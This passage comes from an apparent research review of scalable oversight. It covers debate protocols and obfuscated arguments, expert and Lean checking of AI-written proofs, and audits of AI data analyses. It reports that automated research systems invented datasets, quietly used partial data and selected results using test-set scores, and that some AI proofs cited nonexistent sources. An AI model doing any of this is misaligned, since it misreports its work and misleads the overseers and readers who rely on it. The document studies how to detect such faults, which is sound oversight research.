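| Seven are enough, and Alice says eight are true | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| Six are enough, and Alice says all ten are true | 2 | 8 | 23 |

Each debate ends with one question to the judge. For the conjunctive argument, checking all 1,000 leaves once would take less work than holding 2,995 debates.

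Better rules can't reduce the number of questions much. Li and colleagues prove that any procedure that is right at least 95% of the time must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions, which is 900 for the conjunctive argument and 58 when ρ is 4. This minimum holds even if the opponent is honest, sees the whole tree and can question Alice freely. The proof assumes that each leaf contains a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves.

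The proof shows that if the procedure checks too few leaves, there is always a set of rarely checked leaves whose answers could be reversed to make a true claim false. The procedure will usually fail to detect the change.

The limit counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to the judge, but the critic must first work through the whole argument, all 1,000 leaves in this example.

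The theorem also treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the procedure can use people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. In complexity theory, proof systems that can use the inner workings of the computation do much better. Li and colleagues find it implausible that those methods would carry over to people, because one would need to "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether a milder exception to the black-box assumption might help.

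Similar limits apply to procedures without an honest opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge restore an AI system to a saved state before each question, so that its answers can't depend on the judge's other questions. In a test that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the procedure needed only about 76 of the classifier's answers to check computations that used up to 67 million of them. But like the random checks of Chen and colleagues, it works only for robust computations, which excludes any that a single wrong answer can overturn.

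### Barnes's objection

The mathematics of prover-estimator debate impressed Barnes, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had published. She wrote that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that she had never claimed otherwise. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, meaning how an honest debater with a long, delicate argument can win.

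She also called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The 2025 post already said the work didn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments. The revised paper keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

Barnes made these comments in 2025, before the correction. As she understood the definition, a claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, so conjunctive arguments and proofs in which every step must be right were "out". The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ per level, so it allows a conjunctive argument if ρ is high enough. However, judging that argument takes as much work as checking every leaf. Her objection still holds for any argument too long to check in full.

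One defence of the protocol is that delicate arguments deserve suspicion when they rely on fuzzy human judgements, as Li and colleagues also argue. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and training should encourage her to look for it. In the code-review example, she could write enough tests that no single unconvincing one would matter. According to the 2025 post, stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of the tree. This result also predates the correction, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

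Alice must also know the answers to the new subclaims. Irving pointed out in the comments that mathematicians can rewrite almost any problem to have plenty of redundant evidence, much as an error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message. The rewritten problem would satisfy the stability condition, but Alice might not know how to answer its questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that delicate claims will mostly be mathematical, so that a proof checker can handle them and debate can be kept for the messier empirical ones. The physics debates don't fit this division very well. Their honest arguments mixed calculation with informal steps, such as deciding which forces act on an iceberg, and depended on many of those steps all being correct.

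Barnes suggested looking for rules that use what the debaters know. A judge could trust a long, delicate argument if a capable debater would quickly find any false part. In other arguments, like the factoring argument, no debater could find a false part. Neither protocol distinguishes between the two kinds, because both depend only on how the subclaims combine. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that future rules might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own rules do not.

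### Whether AI systems can learn these strategies

A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. It constructs cases in which two debaters who try to beat each other never learn to give correct answers, whereas two who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. It also finds that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers. These are worst cases in a simplified model of ordinary debate, so they show only that learning can fail.

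In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned from the judge's labels to give better probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

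Neither model learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

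Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into strategies that models can learn by standard methods, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to establish this. The main run had at most 100 rounds of training and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the prover received no more than 20 updates. It was also penalised for departing from its original behaviour, so it isn't surprising that it barely changed. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds, and even that model is tiny compared with the systems that would write long research.

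The study also didn't test obfuscated arguments. The researchers used shallow debate trees, built no examples with a hidden flaw, and didn't measure whether the prover was hiding anything. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant subclaims can't produce either an obfuscated argument or an honest one. Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits. They propose making the judge's labels reliable first, then training the estimator separately on well-formed subclaims, and testing deep trees with hidden flaws only once both models are learning steadily.

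## Multi-page mathematical proofs

A 300-step proof fails if a single step is false, and the debate rules in the previous section do not reduce a judge's work on such arguments. But proofs are the only long arguments that a computer can check from beginning to end, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that proof checkers will handle most delicate claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems. Fewer than half of the main results came with a computer-checked proof, so people still have to judge many long proofs by reading them.

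### Why proofs are fragile but easy to expand

Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid step, and they can split any valid step into smaller ones. For example, a reader who doubts that the sum of two odd numbers is even can ask for the algebra: the numbers are 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1 for whole numbers *a* and *b*, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1). A reader who still has doubts can ask which rules of arithmetic justify the last equation. The questions end when every line follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier line by a single rule of logic, whereas in the water-pump example they ended at a meter reading that somebody had to trust.

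Mathematics also puts the burden of proof on the author. In the factoring example, Bob was stuck because he couldn't tell which of Alice's intervals contained a factor. A journal referee in his place wouldn't need to know, because the referee could ask Alice to prove that each interval contained no factor, and she would fail on at least one.

As in doubly-efficient debate, an author therefore can't hide a flaw in a fully written-out proof from a critic who reads every line.

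Hardly anybody writes proofs this way, though. Authors skip whatever they expect a specialist to fill in, and write "by a standard argument" or cite another paper instead. Suppose a long paper has 200 such gaps, all of which look plausible to a specialist, and one of them can't be filled. The specialist is in much the same position as Bob. Having the author try to fill all 200 would settle the matter, but it might take months, and the referee would then have to read the result.

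Because a proof is conjunctive, one false step makes it fail as written, but the author can often replace that step and keep the theorem. A judge therefore wants to know both where an error is and whether anyone can repair it.

### Errors that went unnoticed for years

In his 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors.

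The first mistake was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, and none noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications.

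Readers missed this error for about seven years, but it was not impossible to locate, since somebody found it by going through the argument step by step. Voevodsky's explanation was that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be correct.

The second case comes closer to an obfuscated argument. In 1991 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, a kind of higher-dimensional algebraic structure. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample but couldn't say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof, so it wasn't clear whether the proof or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

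Simpson was in the position of an honest debater who has good reason to think a conclusion is false but can't point to the false step. However, Voevodsky didn't describe a long search through the proof by people as able as its authors, and such a search might have found the flaw. Simpson also had a counterexample, which honest debaters often lack and which a judge can check without reading the disputed proof. Even so, it took fifteen years to persuade one of the authors.

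### Experts grading AI-written proofs

The best evidence about errors in AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians. In February 2026, they released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They let anyone attempt the questions and didn't grade the attempts.

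OpenAI posted its model's proofs on 14 February and initially thought the proof for Problem 2 was likely correct. Within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analyses, the company concluded that it was wrong. OpenAI's staff had selected the best of several attempts at some problems and used ChatGPT to help with verification. The company still believed at least five of the ten proofs were very probably correct.

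*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which was a proper benchmark. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their unpublished research, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them and could use up to 12 pages per solution. They produced 39 solutions, because one attempt failed for technical reasons. About 30 specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each, and didn't know which system had written them.

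The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. They classed an error or gap as a minor revision if they judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. This required them to judge both whether a proof contained an error and how seriously the error threatened the result.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed, with a solution judged flawless or in need of only minor revisions. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

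The referees often complained that solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by invoking "standard arguments" or citing papers that didn't contain it. In 12 of the 39, referees found a citation that was wrong, didn't support the claim or didn't exist. One solution to a probability problem depended on two lemmas that the referees couldn't find in the papers cited for them. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of the lemmas, and all three recommended rejection.

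Errors like these make a proof worse but easier to check, because a specialist knows to look most closely at the hard steps and the citations. A reader can look up a citation, as the judge in the code-review example looked up a version number. An obfuscated argument is harder to check because its false step looks like all the others.

The referees also had help that they wouldn't have with an open problem, because another expert had already checked a human solution to each question. The Princeton system tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 was no, when it is yes. A referee who knows the right answer can reject such a proof without finding the step that fails.

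First Proof can't show how many errors the referees missed. A flawed solution counted as a pass if nobody who read it noticed the flaw. Referees are also much scarcer than proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117 in total, while the project needed three specialists for every problem.

### Training models to find the wrong step

AI systems could do some of this refereeing, and *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) tests whether they can find the step where a solution goes wrong. It contains 3,400 worked solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct, and a model had to do the same. The score combines accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions. GPT-4o scored 79 on the school problems and 54 on the hardest olympiad set, while o1-mini, an early reasoning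 model, scored 93 and 82.

Those models are two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's critics. The test is also limited to errors that human annotators found. The researchers discarded solutions on which the annotators couldn't agree, which makes the answer key more reliable but excludes any solution whose flaw the annotators couldn't locate.

Developers also train critics directly. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already uses a debate-like procedure in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. They cite as an example *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

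Shao and colleagues had experts score model-written proofs of competition-style problems as 1, 0.5 or 0, then trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. But the verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof while inventing faults. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and also rewarded the verifier for passing this check. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its predicted scores stayed just as accurate.

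The second model supplied those quality ratings, so the improvement partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to score with that model. The check should still reduce false alarms, which become a bigger problem as proofs get longer. However, it gives the verifier little credit for correctly judging a proof wrong when it can't locate the error, which is the position of an honest critic of an obfuscated argument.

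### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on problems that, unlike First Proof's, had no known solutions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model. OpenAI grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families, each of which has a main result and may include consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

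*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. It also reports that 42% of the problems, about 156, have a complete proof in Lean, which leaves about 216 for people to check. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

The claims vary widely in importance. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

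OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and said it would correct them quickly and keep the earlier versions public. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been published without full verification. OpenAI had been more cautious two months earlier, in August, when it published ten results in a 249-page document and supplied a formal proof for every one, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

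OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release because of a single sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. The company said its own audit had found the problems. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

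The sign error shows how a single false step can spread through work that builds on it. OpenAI found the error soon after release and could say exactly what was wrong, so the case doesn't show that the false step was hard to locate. The other 14 manuscripts needed only revision, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this isn't an error rate, since nobody had checked the rest in the same detail.

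One reason for caution about the unformalised results is that OpenAI posed thousands of hard problems and published the successes. As an invented example, suppose the model solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and a convincing but wrong proof passes OpenAI's screening for 2% of the other 3,700. OpenAI would then publish 300 sound results and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the published results would be wrong.

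Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about a high-profile result, and the reply described that result as "a serious hallucination". A judge can do little with an answer like this unless it identifies a specific fault, because a critic might give the same answer about an obfuscated argument, a badly written proof or a correct proof that it had failed to understand.

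### What a proof checker settles

Readers don't need to search a Lean proof for faulty inferences. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every line follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier lines. The kernel checks every step in full, however standard the step looks, whoever wrote it and however long the proof is.

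This matters most for proofs that nobody could read, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released without a conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Mathematicians will need months to learn how the proof works, but they can accept the theorem before they understand it.

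The checker can't verify that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 equals *p* + *q*, where *p* is prime and *q* is prime. If the person translating it into Lean writes "or" instead of "and", the statement becomes trivial, since any even number greater than 2 is 2 plus some number, and 2 is prime. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and every inference in it would be valid.

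So even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that:

- the formal statement has the same meaning as the claim in the paper, with no extra hypotheses;
- the definitions behind it are the usual ones;
- the proof uses only accepted axioms and contains no placeholder for a missing part;
- the written paper gives the same argument as the Lean file, if anyone intends to rely on the paper.

Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, which covers most of the third item. The second can be harder than it sounds. For instance, by Lean's usual conventions, 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers, and 1/0 is also 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something different in Lean.

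Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that many people have already examined. A theorem about more exotic objects may need hundreds of lines of new definitions, and an AI system may have written those too. A mistake in them could go unnoticed, but testing definitions on cases with known answers is a good way for critics to look for one. If somebody defines "prime" wrongly, for example, trying to prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not may well reveal the mistake.

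When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, four days after publication, mathematicians had yet to check whether its formal statements expressed the original problems. At that point, the 42% figure meant that a computer had accepted proofs of about 156 of these statements.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

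If the Lean proof differs from the proof in the paper, it gives no assurance that the paper's proof is correct. This makes little difference to someone who only needs the theorem. But a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper could be using one that is wrong and was never checked in Lean.

### Outside checking since October

Specialists have started reviewing some of the best-known results. Two of OpenAI's manuscripts concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis. One claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the other claims the weaker bound of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that in October Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. He and others were still reviewing its argument and sources.

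The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November showed that both bounds are true. The hypothesis puts every non-trivial zero at a real part of exactly 1/2, so none can be above 7/8 or 11/12. But either of OpenAI's two arguments could still contain a false step, like the case for the pump at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour. A false step would matter to anyone who hopes to use the same methods on related functions, which the new theorem may not cover.

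OpenAI handled its next results differently. On 26 October it announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to examine the disproof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, OpenAI immediately published the written proof and a Lean version so that other researchers could check them too.

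The company also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound foundation. It withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as wanting "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Five people could miss many errors in a proof this long, and nobody else can check it until it is public.

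Most of the 722 manuscripts won't get this much attention. First Proof used at least two referees for each of its 39 short solutions, for a total of at least 78 reports. Two referees for each manuscript would take 1,444 reports. There appears to be no public count of how many manuscripts have been read in full by outside mathematicians.

More Lean proofs would reduce the backlog. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI systems' ability to translate proofs into Lean was changing the field. These translations could also help answer questions that First Proof leaves open. For example, translating every solution that the referees passed could reveal false steps they had missed.

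If the proof were obfuscated, the translators would instead have strong evidence that the theorem was false, perhaps a counterexample verified in Lean, and a long list of steps that they had been unable to prove. Any of those steps could be the false one, because a true step can also be too difficult to translate. If equally able critics also failed to narrow down the list, the proof would meet the conditions that Barnes and Christiano set out. No one appears to have documented an AI-written proof like this.

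## Data analyses and experimental pipelines

Empirical work gives a judge a way to reject a false conclusion even when nobody can say where the argument went wrong. Someone who doubts a data analysis can often collect new data and see whether the result holds up, without reading the original code. A mathematician who doubts a theorem has to find either a counterexample or the gap in the proof.

Much of the evidence for an empirical claim lies outside the text. A reader can check a fully written-out proof from the text alone, but cannot tell from a survey paper whether the interviewers really visited the households on their list.

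### A social-science project

The AI agent that Li and colleagues describe, which carries out a whole project in quantitative social science, is easier to examine with some invented details. Suppose a government asks it whether free bus passes helped young people find work. Forty towns introduced the passes in the same year, and the agent has employment figures from before and after for these towns and many others. It has at least four decisions to make:

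| Decision | Options a reasonable researcher might consider |
|---|---|
| Data | a labour survey, tax records, or the two combined |
| Exclusions | none, people who moved house, very small towns, or both |
| Model | five ways of adjusting for differences between towns |
| Subgroups | all young people, or one of eleven groups by age, sex and region |

These options allow 3 × 4 × 5 × 12 = 720 different analyses. If the passes had no effect and each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 36 would show a statistically significant effect.

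Suppose the agent uses the survey and pairs each of the forty towns with a similar town that had no passes. In 34 of the pairs, youth employment rose more in the town with passes. The claim that this happened in most pairs is stable, in the sense used by the newer debate rules, because at least 14 of those 34 comparisons would have to be wrong to overturn it. If the claim is false, a critic who checks five of the 34 at random has at least a 94% chance of finding an error.

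Other claims in the same paper are more fragile. The agent might add that the passes worked best for women under 20 in coastal towns, a group with only 61 people in the survey. Misclassifying three of them could make that result disappear. The claim that the passes *caused* the rise depends on nothing else having changed in those forty towns. If the same councils also opened job centres that year, the main conclusion would be unsupported even if every number in the paper were right.

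Even the forty comparisons may be less independent than they look. Perhaps the survey office began counting unpaid trainees as employed, and trainee schemes were more common in the towns with passes. This would bias all the comparisons in the same direction, but a critic who checked individual pairs against the survey would find every calculation correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments in empirical science to be stable because such arguments combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That fits their drug example, which counts separate studies. Within a single study, however, most steps depend on earlier ones, and one script prepares the dataset that all later steps use. A judge can easily mistake forty results that depend on that script for forty independent pieces of evidence.

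### A machine-learning experiment

The same thing can happen in a machine-learning experiment. As another invented example, an agent trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays. It has 10,000 images, four from each of 2,500 patients, and half of the patients have the disease. The agent:

1. converts all the images to the same size and brightness;
2. sets aside 2,000 images at random for testing;
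3. trains the model on the other 8,000, five times, from different random starting points;
4. measures how often each of the five versions is right about the test images;
5. reports the average, 94%.

Many small errors would hardly affect this figure. If 20 of the test images are labeled with the wrong diagnosis, the accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. If one training run out of five goes badly, its score will stand out.

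An error in step 2 does much more damage. The agent split the data by image instead of by patient, so about 99% of the test images show a patient who also appears in the training images. The model can score well by matching a patient's ribs to a training image with a known diagnosis. On patients it has never seen, it might be right only 80% of the time. The five runs agree because they all used the same split.

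Researchers call this mistake data leakage, and it is common. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting such mistakes in scientific code, cites 2023 work by Kapoor and Narayanan that documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. The original authors missed these errors, but somebody later located each one, so they weren't obfuscated in the technical sense. A reviewer who knows about leakage will look at the split first.

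### Code that nobody can inspect

The data split is harder to inspect if it is somewhere in the middle of 3,000 lines of code. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a giant Python function that is probably full of bugs nobody can locate. Such a function could just as well contain a data analysis that cleans the data, merges the files, makes the split, fits the model and prints the result.

A judge learns very little from the suspicion that there is a bug somewhere in the function. *scicode-lint* also cites a 2015 estimate by Soergel that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis almost certainly contains at least one error that changes the output. If this is roughly right, a critic can say "there's a mistake in here somewhere" about almost any analysis and be correct. Most such mistakes presumably change a figure slightly without affecting the conclusion, so the judge needs to know whether this function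 has one that changes the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often estimate from the structure of code where bugs are likely, and then ask for tests. For research code, a good test is to run the whole function on data for which the right answer is known. In the X-ray example, the reviewer could randomly shuffle the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's four images together. The images would then contain no information about the diagnoses, so the accuracy should drop to about 50%. If it stays at 70%, the judge knows the function has a serious fault before anyone has found the faulty line.

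The wrong test can miss the leak, however. If the reviewer shuffles the diagnoses image by image, the four images of one patient no longer share a diagnosis, so recognising the patient doesn't help. The accuracy then drops to 50% despite the leak, and the function passes.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a related idea to check whether automated research systems look at test data they shouldn't use. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With 20% of the labels wrong, even someone who knows the rule can expect to score only 80%. A score well above this would show that the test data had reached the system, by whatever route. Neither of the two systems they examined appeared to have looked at the test data.

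### Reruns and replications

Checks that don't require anyone to find the flaw differ greatly in what they catch. The table shows four of them applied to the X-ray result.

| Check | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's code again | a figure copied wrongly into the paper, or a result that varies from run to run | the leak |
| Draw a new random split of the images | an unusually easy set of test images | the leak, because every such split has it |
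| Have someone else write a new program from the paper's description | bugs in the agent's code | the leak, if the description tells them to split the images at random |
| Test the model on patients from another hospital | the leak | faults common to both hospitals, such as diagnoses based on the same unreliable blood test |

A rerun is the easiest check, but it repeats any error in the code or data. Reruns also often fail for mundane reasons, such as missing packages and wrong file paths. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) describes a benchmark of research scripts broken by such problems and examines whether language models can repair them. These faults are easy to notice because they stop the program, but data leakage does not. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that coding errors can carry over into the written paper, where a polished account may hide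 how weak the evidence is.

Having a second AI system rewrite the program is more informative, but less so if both systems are copies of one model. Both may split the data by image, for example, because most of the code they learned from does.

New data are the strongest check because they can count against the conclusion whatever the flaw is. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a replication would succeed 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. One failed replication lowers the judge's confidence to 17%, and a second, independent failure lowers it to 4%. The judge can then reject the claim without finding a false step. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no comparable evidence to show the judge.

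A failed replication can have other explanations, though. The second hospital may use different X-ray machines, so the model could do worse there even without a leak. Other replications are impossible or take too long. The forty towns have already introduced bus passes, and nobody can go back and withhold them. A judge could wait for other towns to try the scheme, but that may take years, and an AI system can produce hundreds of such analyses in the meantime. Judges will have to assess most of them from the text, the code and the data.

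### Selective reporting

A reader can check every sentence of a paper, find nothing false, and still be misled. The unwritten rule about subgroups that Li and colleagues mention exists for this reason. If the bus passes had no effect in any of 200 subgroups, about ten would show a significant effect by chance. The agent could report one of those ten with the correct sample size and *p*-value and still mislead the reader by leaving out the other 199 results.

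The agent knows about the other 199, or at least has a record of them that an opponent could show to the judge, so this isn't obfuscation in the technical sense, and neither is withholding the water pump's repair records. In a less clear case, the agent looks at a chart, notices that the coastal towns seem to do well, and tests only those. It can truthfully report that it ran one test, but the log will record that it looked at the chart first, so someone can locate the fault here too.

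Luo and colleagues studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run many experiments and use an internal score to choose which to report. They found that in both systems the score had access to test results and favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. As a rough illustration, suppose a system tries 20 methods that are all really 80% accurate and tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best method will score about 82.4% on average, and the paper will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

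The systems also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data they had received, without mentioning it in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked flattering performance metrics.

The researchers then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could detect these faults. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated work. The improvement is also a reason for a judge to refuse any analysis submitted as a paper alone. Even with the logs and code, the auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time, although the people who designed the experiment knew what to look for and could find it.

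### Planted errors

Researchers usually measure how well reviewers find errors by planting errors in papers. According to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), controlled studies have shown that human experts can miss major errors in a paper and recommend it for publication. Language models also missed errors in early tests. Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and the models found 7 of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Xi and colleagues add that GPT-4 did worse when asked for a general review than when asked to look for errors.

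Xi and colleagues built a much larger test from papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held, and filtered out changes that were too obvious. This produced 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read the papers and ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error.

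| Model | Error among its first 3 passages | Among its first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A judge who checked all ten of GPT-5's suggestions and recognised any planted error among them would have caught about two in five of the planted errors. These models are a year old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. But the score doesn't show how many sound passages a model would flag in a paper without a planted error.

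A model inserted every error in this test, so the location of each one was known. The alternative is to collect papers that turned out to be wrong. Xi and colleagues point out that an earlier dataset did this with withdrawn papers, but the authors' notes often don't specify the exact error, which makes them a poor answer key. These notes may also be one of the better places to look for obfuscated arguments, since some authors may have learned that their result was false without finding out why. Other authors will have known what the error was and just written a short note.

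Planted errors also complicate scoring. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that a published paper may already contain a real error, and if a model reports it, an automatic scorer will count the report as a false alarm. It also recommends planting errors that keep the algebra consistent but get the physics wrong, such as using a formula under conditions where it isn't valid. A reader can't catch these by checking that each line follows from the one before.

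Tests on code have given much higher catch rates. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and review analysis tools for X-ray astronomy. Its developers planted 65 defects, each in a separate copy of the software, and sent the copies through the system's checks and code review. The checks stopped 64 of them. One reviewer in the system, the co-lead, rejected 46 of the defective copies, 44 for the planted defect and two for other reasons, without finding the planted defect.

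The score of 64 out of 65 may overstate the system's performance, because the developers chose both the defects and the checks. They knew of no established benchmark to use instead. They also submitted 69 harmless changes, and the reviewers objected to some of them. Most of these objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code, as one would expect if nearly all research code has flaws.

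### Errors nobody planted

Student projects contain plenty of natural errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used 72 data analyses from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. In each, two or three students fitted a model of a hidden process to data recorded over time, for example to infer the course of an epidemic from reported cases. About five other students with access to the code reviewed each project, and the instructor combined their reviews with his own comments. Four versions of an AI reviewer, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, then read the same reports and code.

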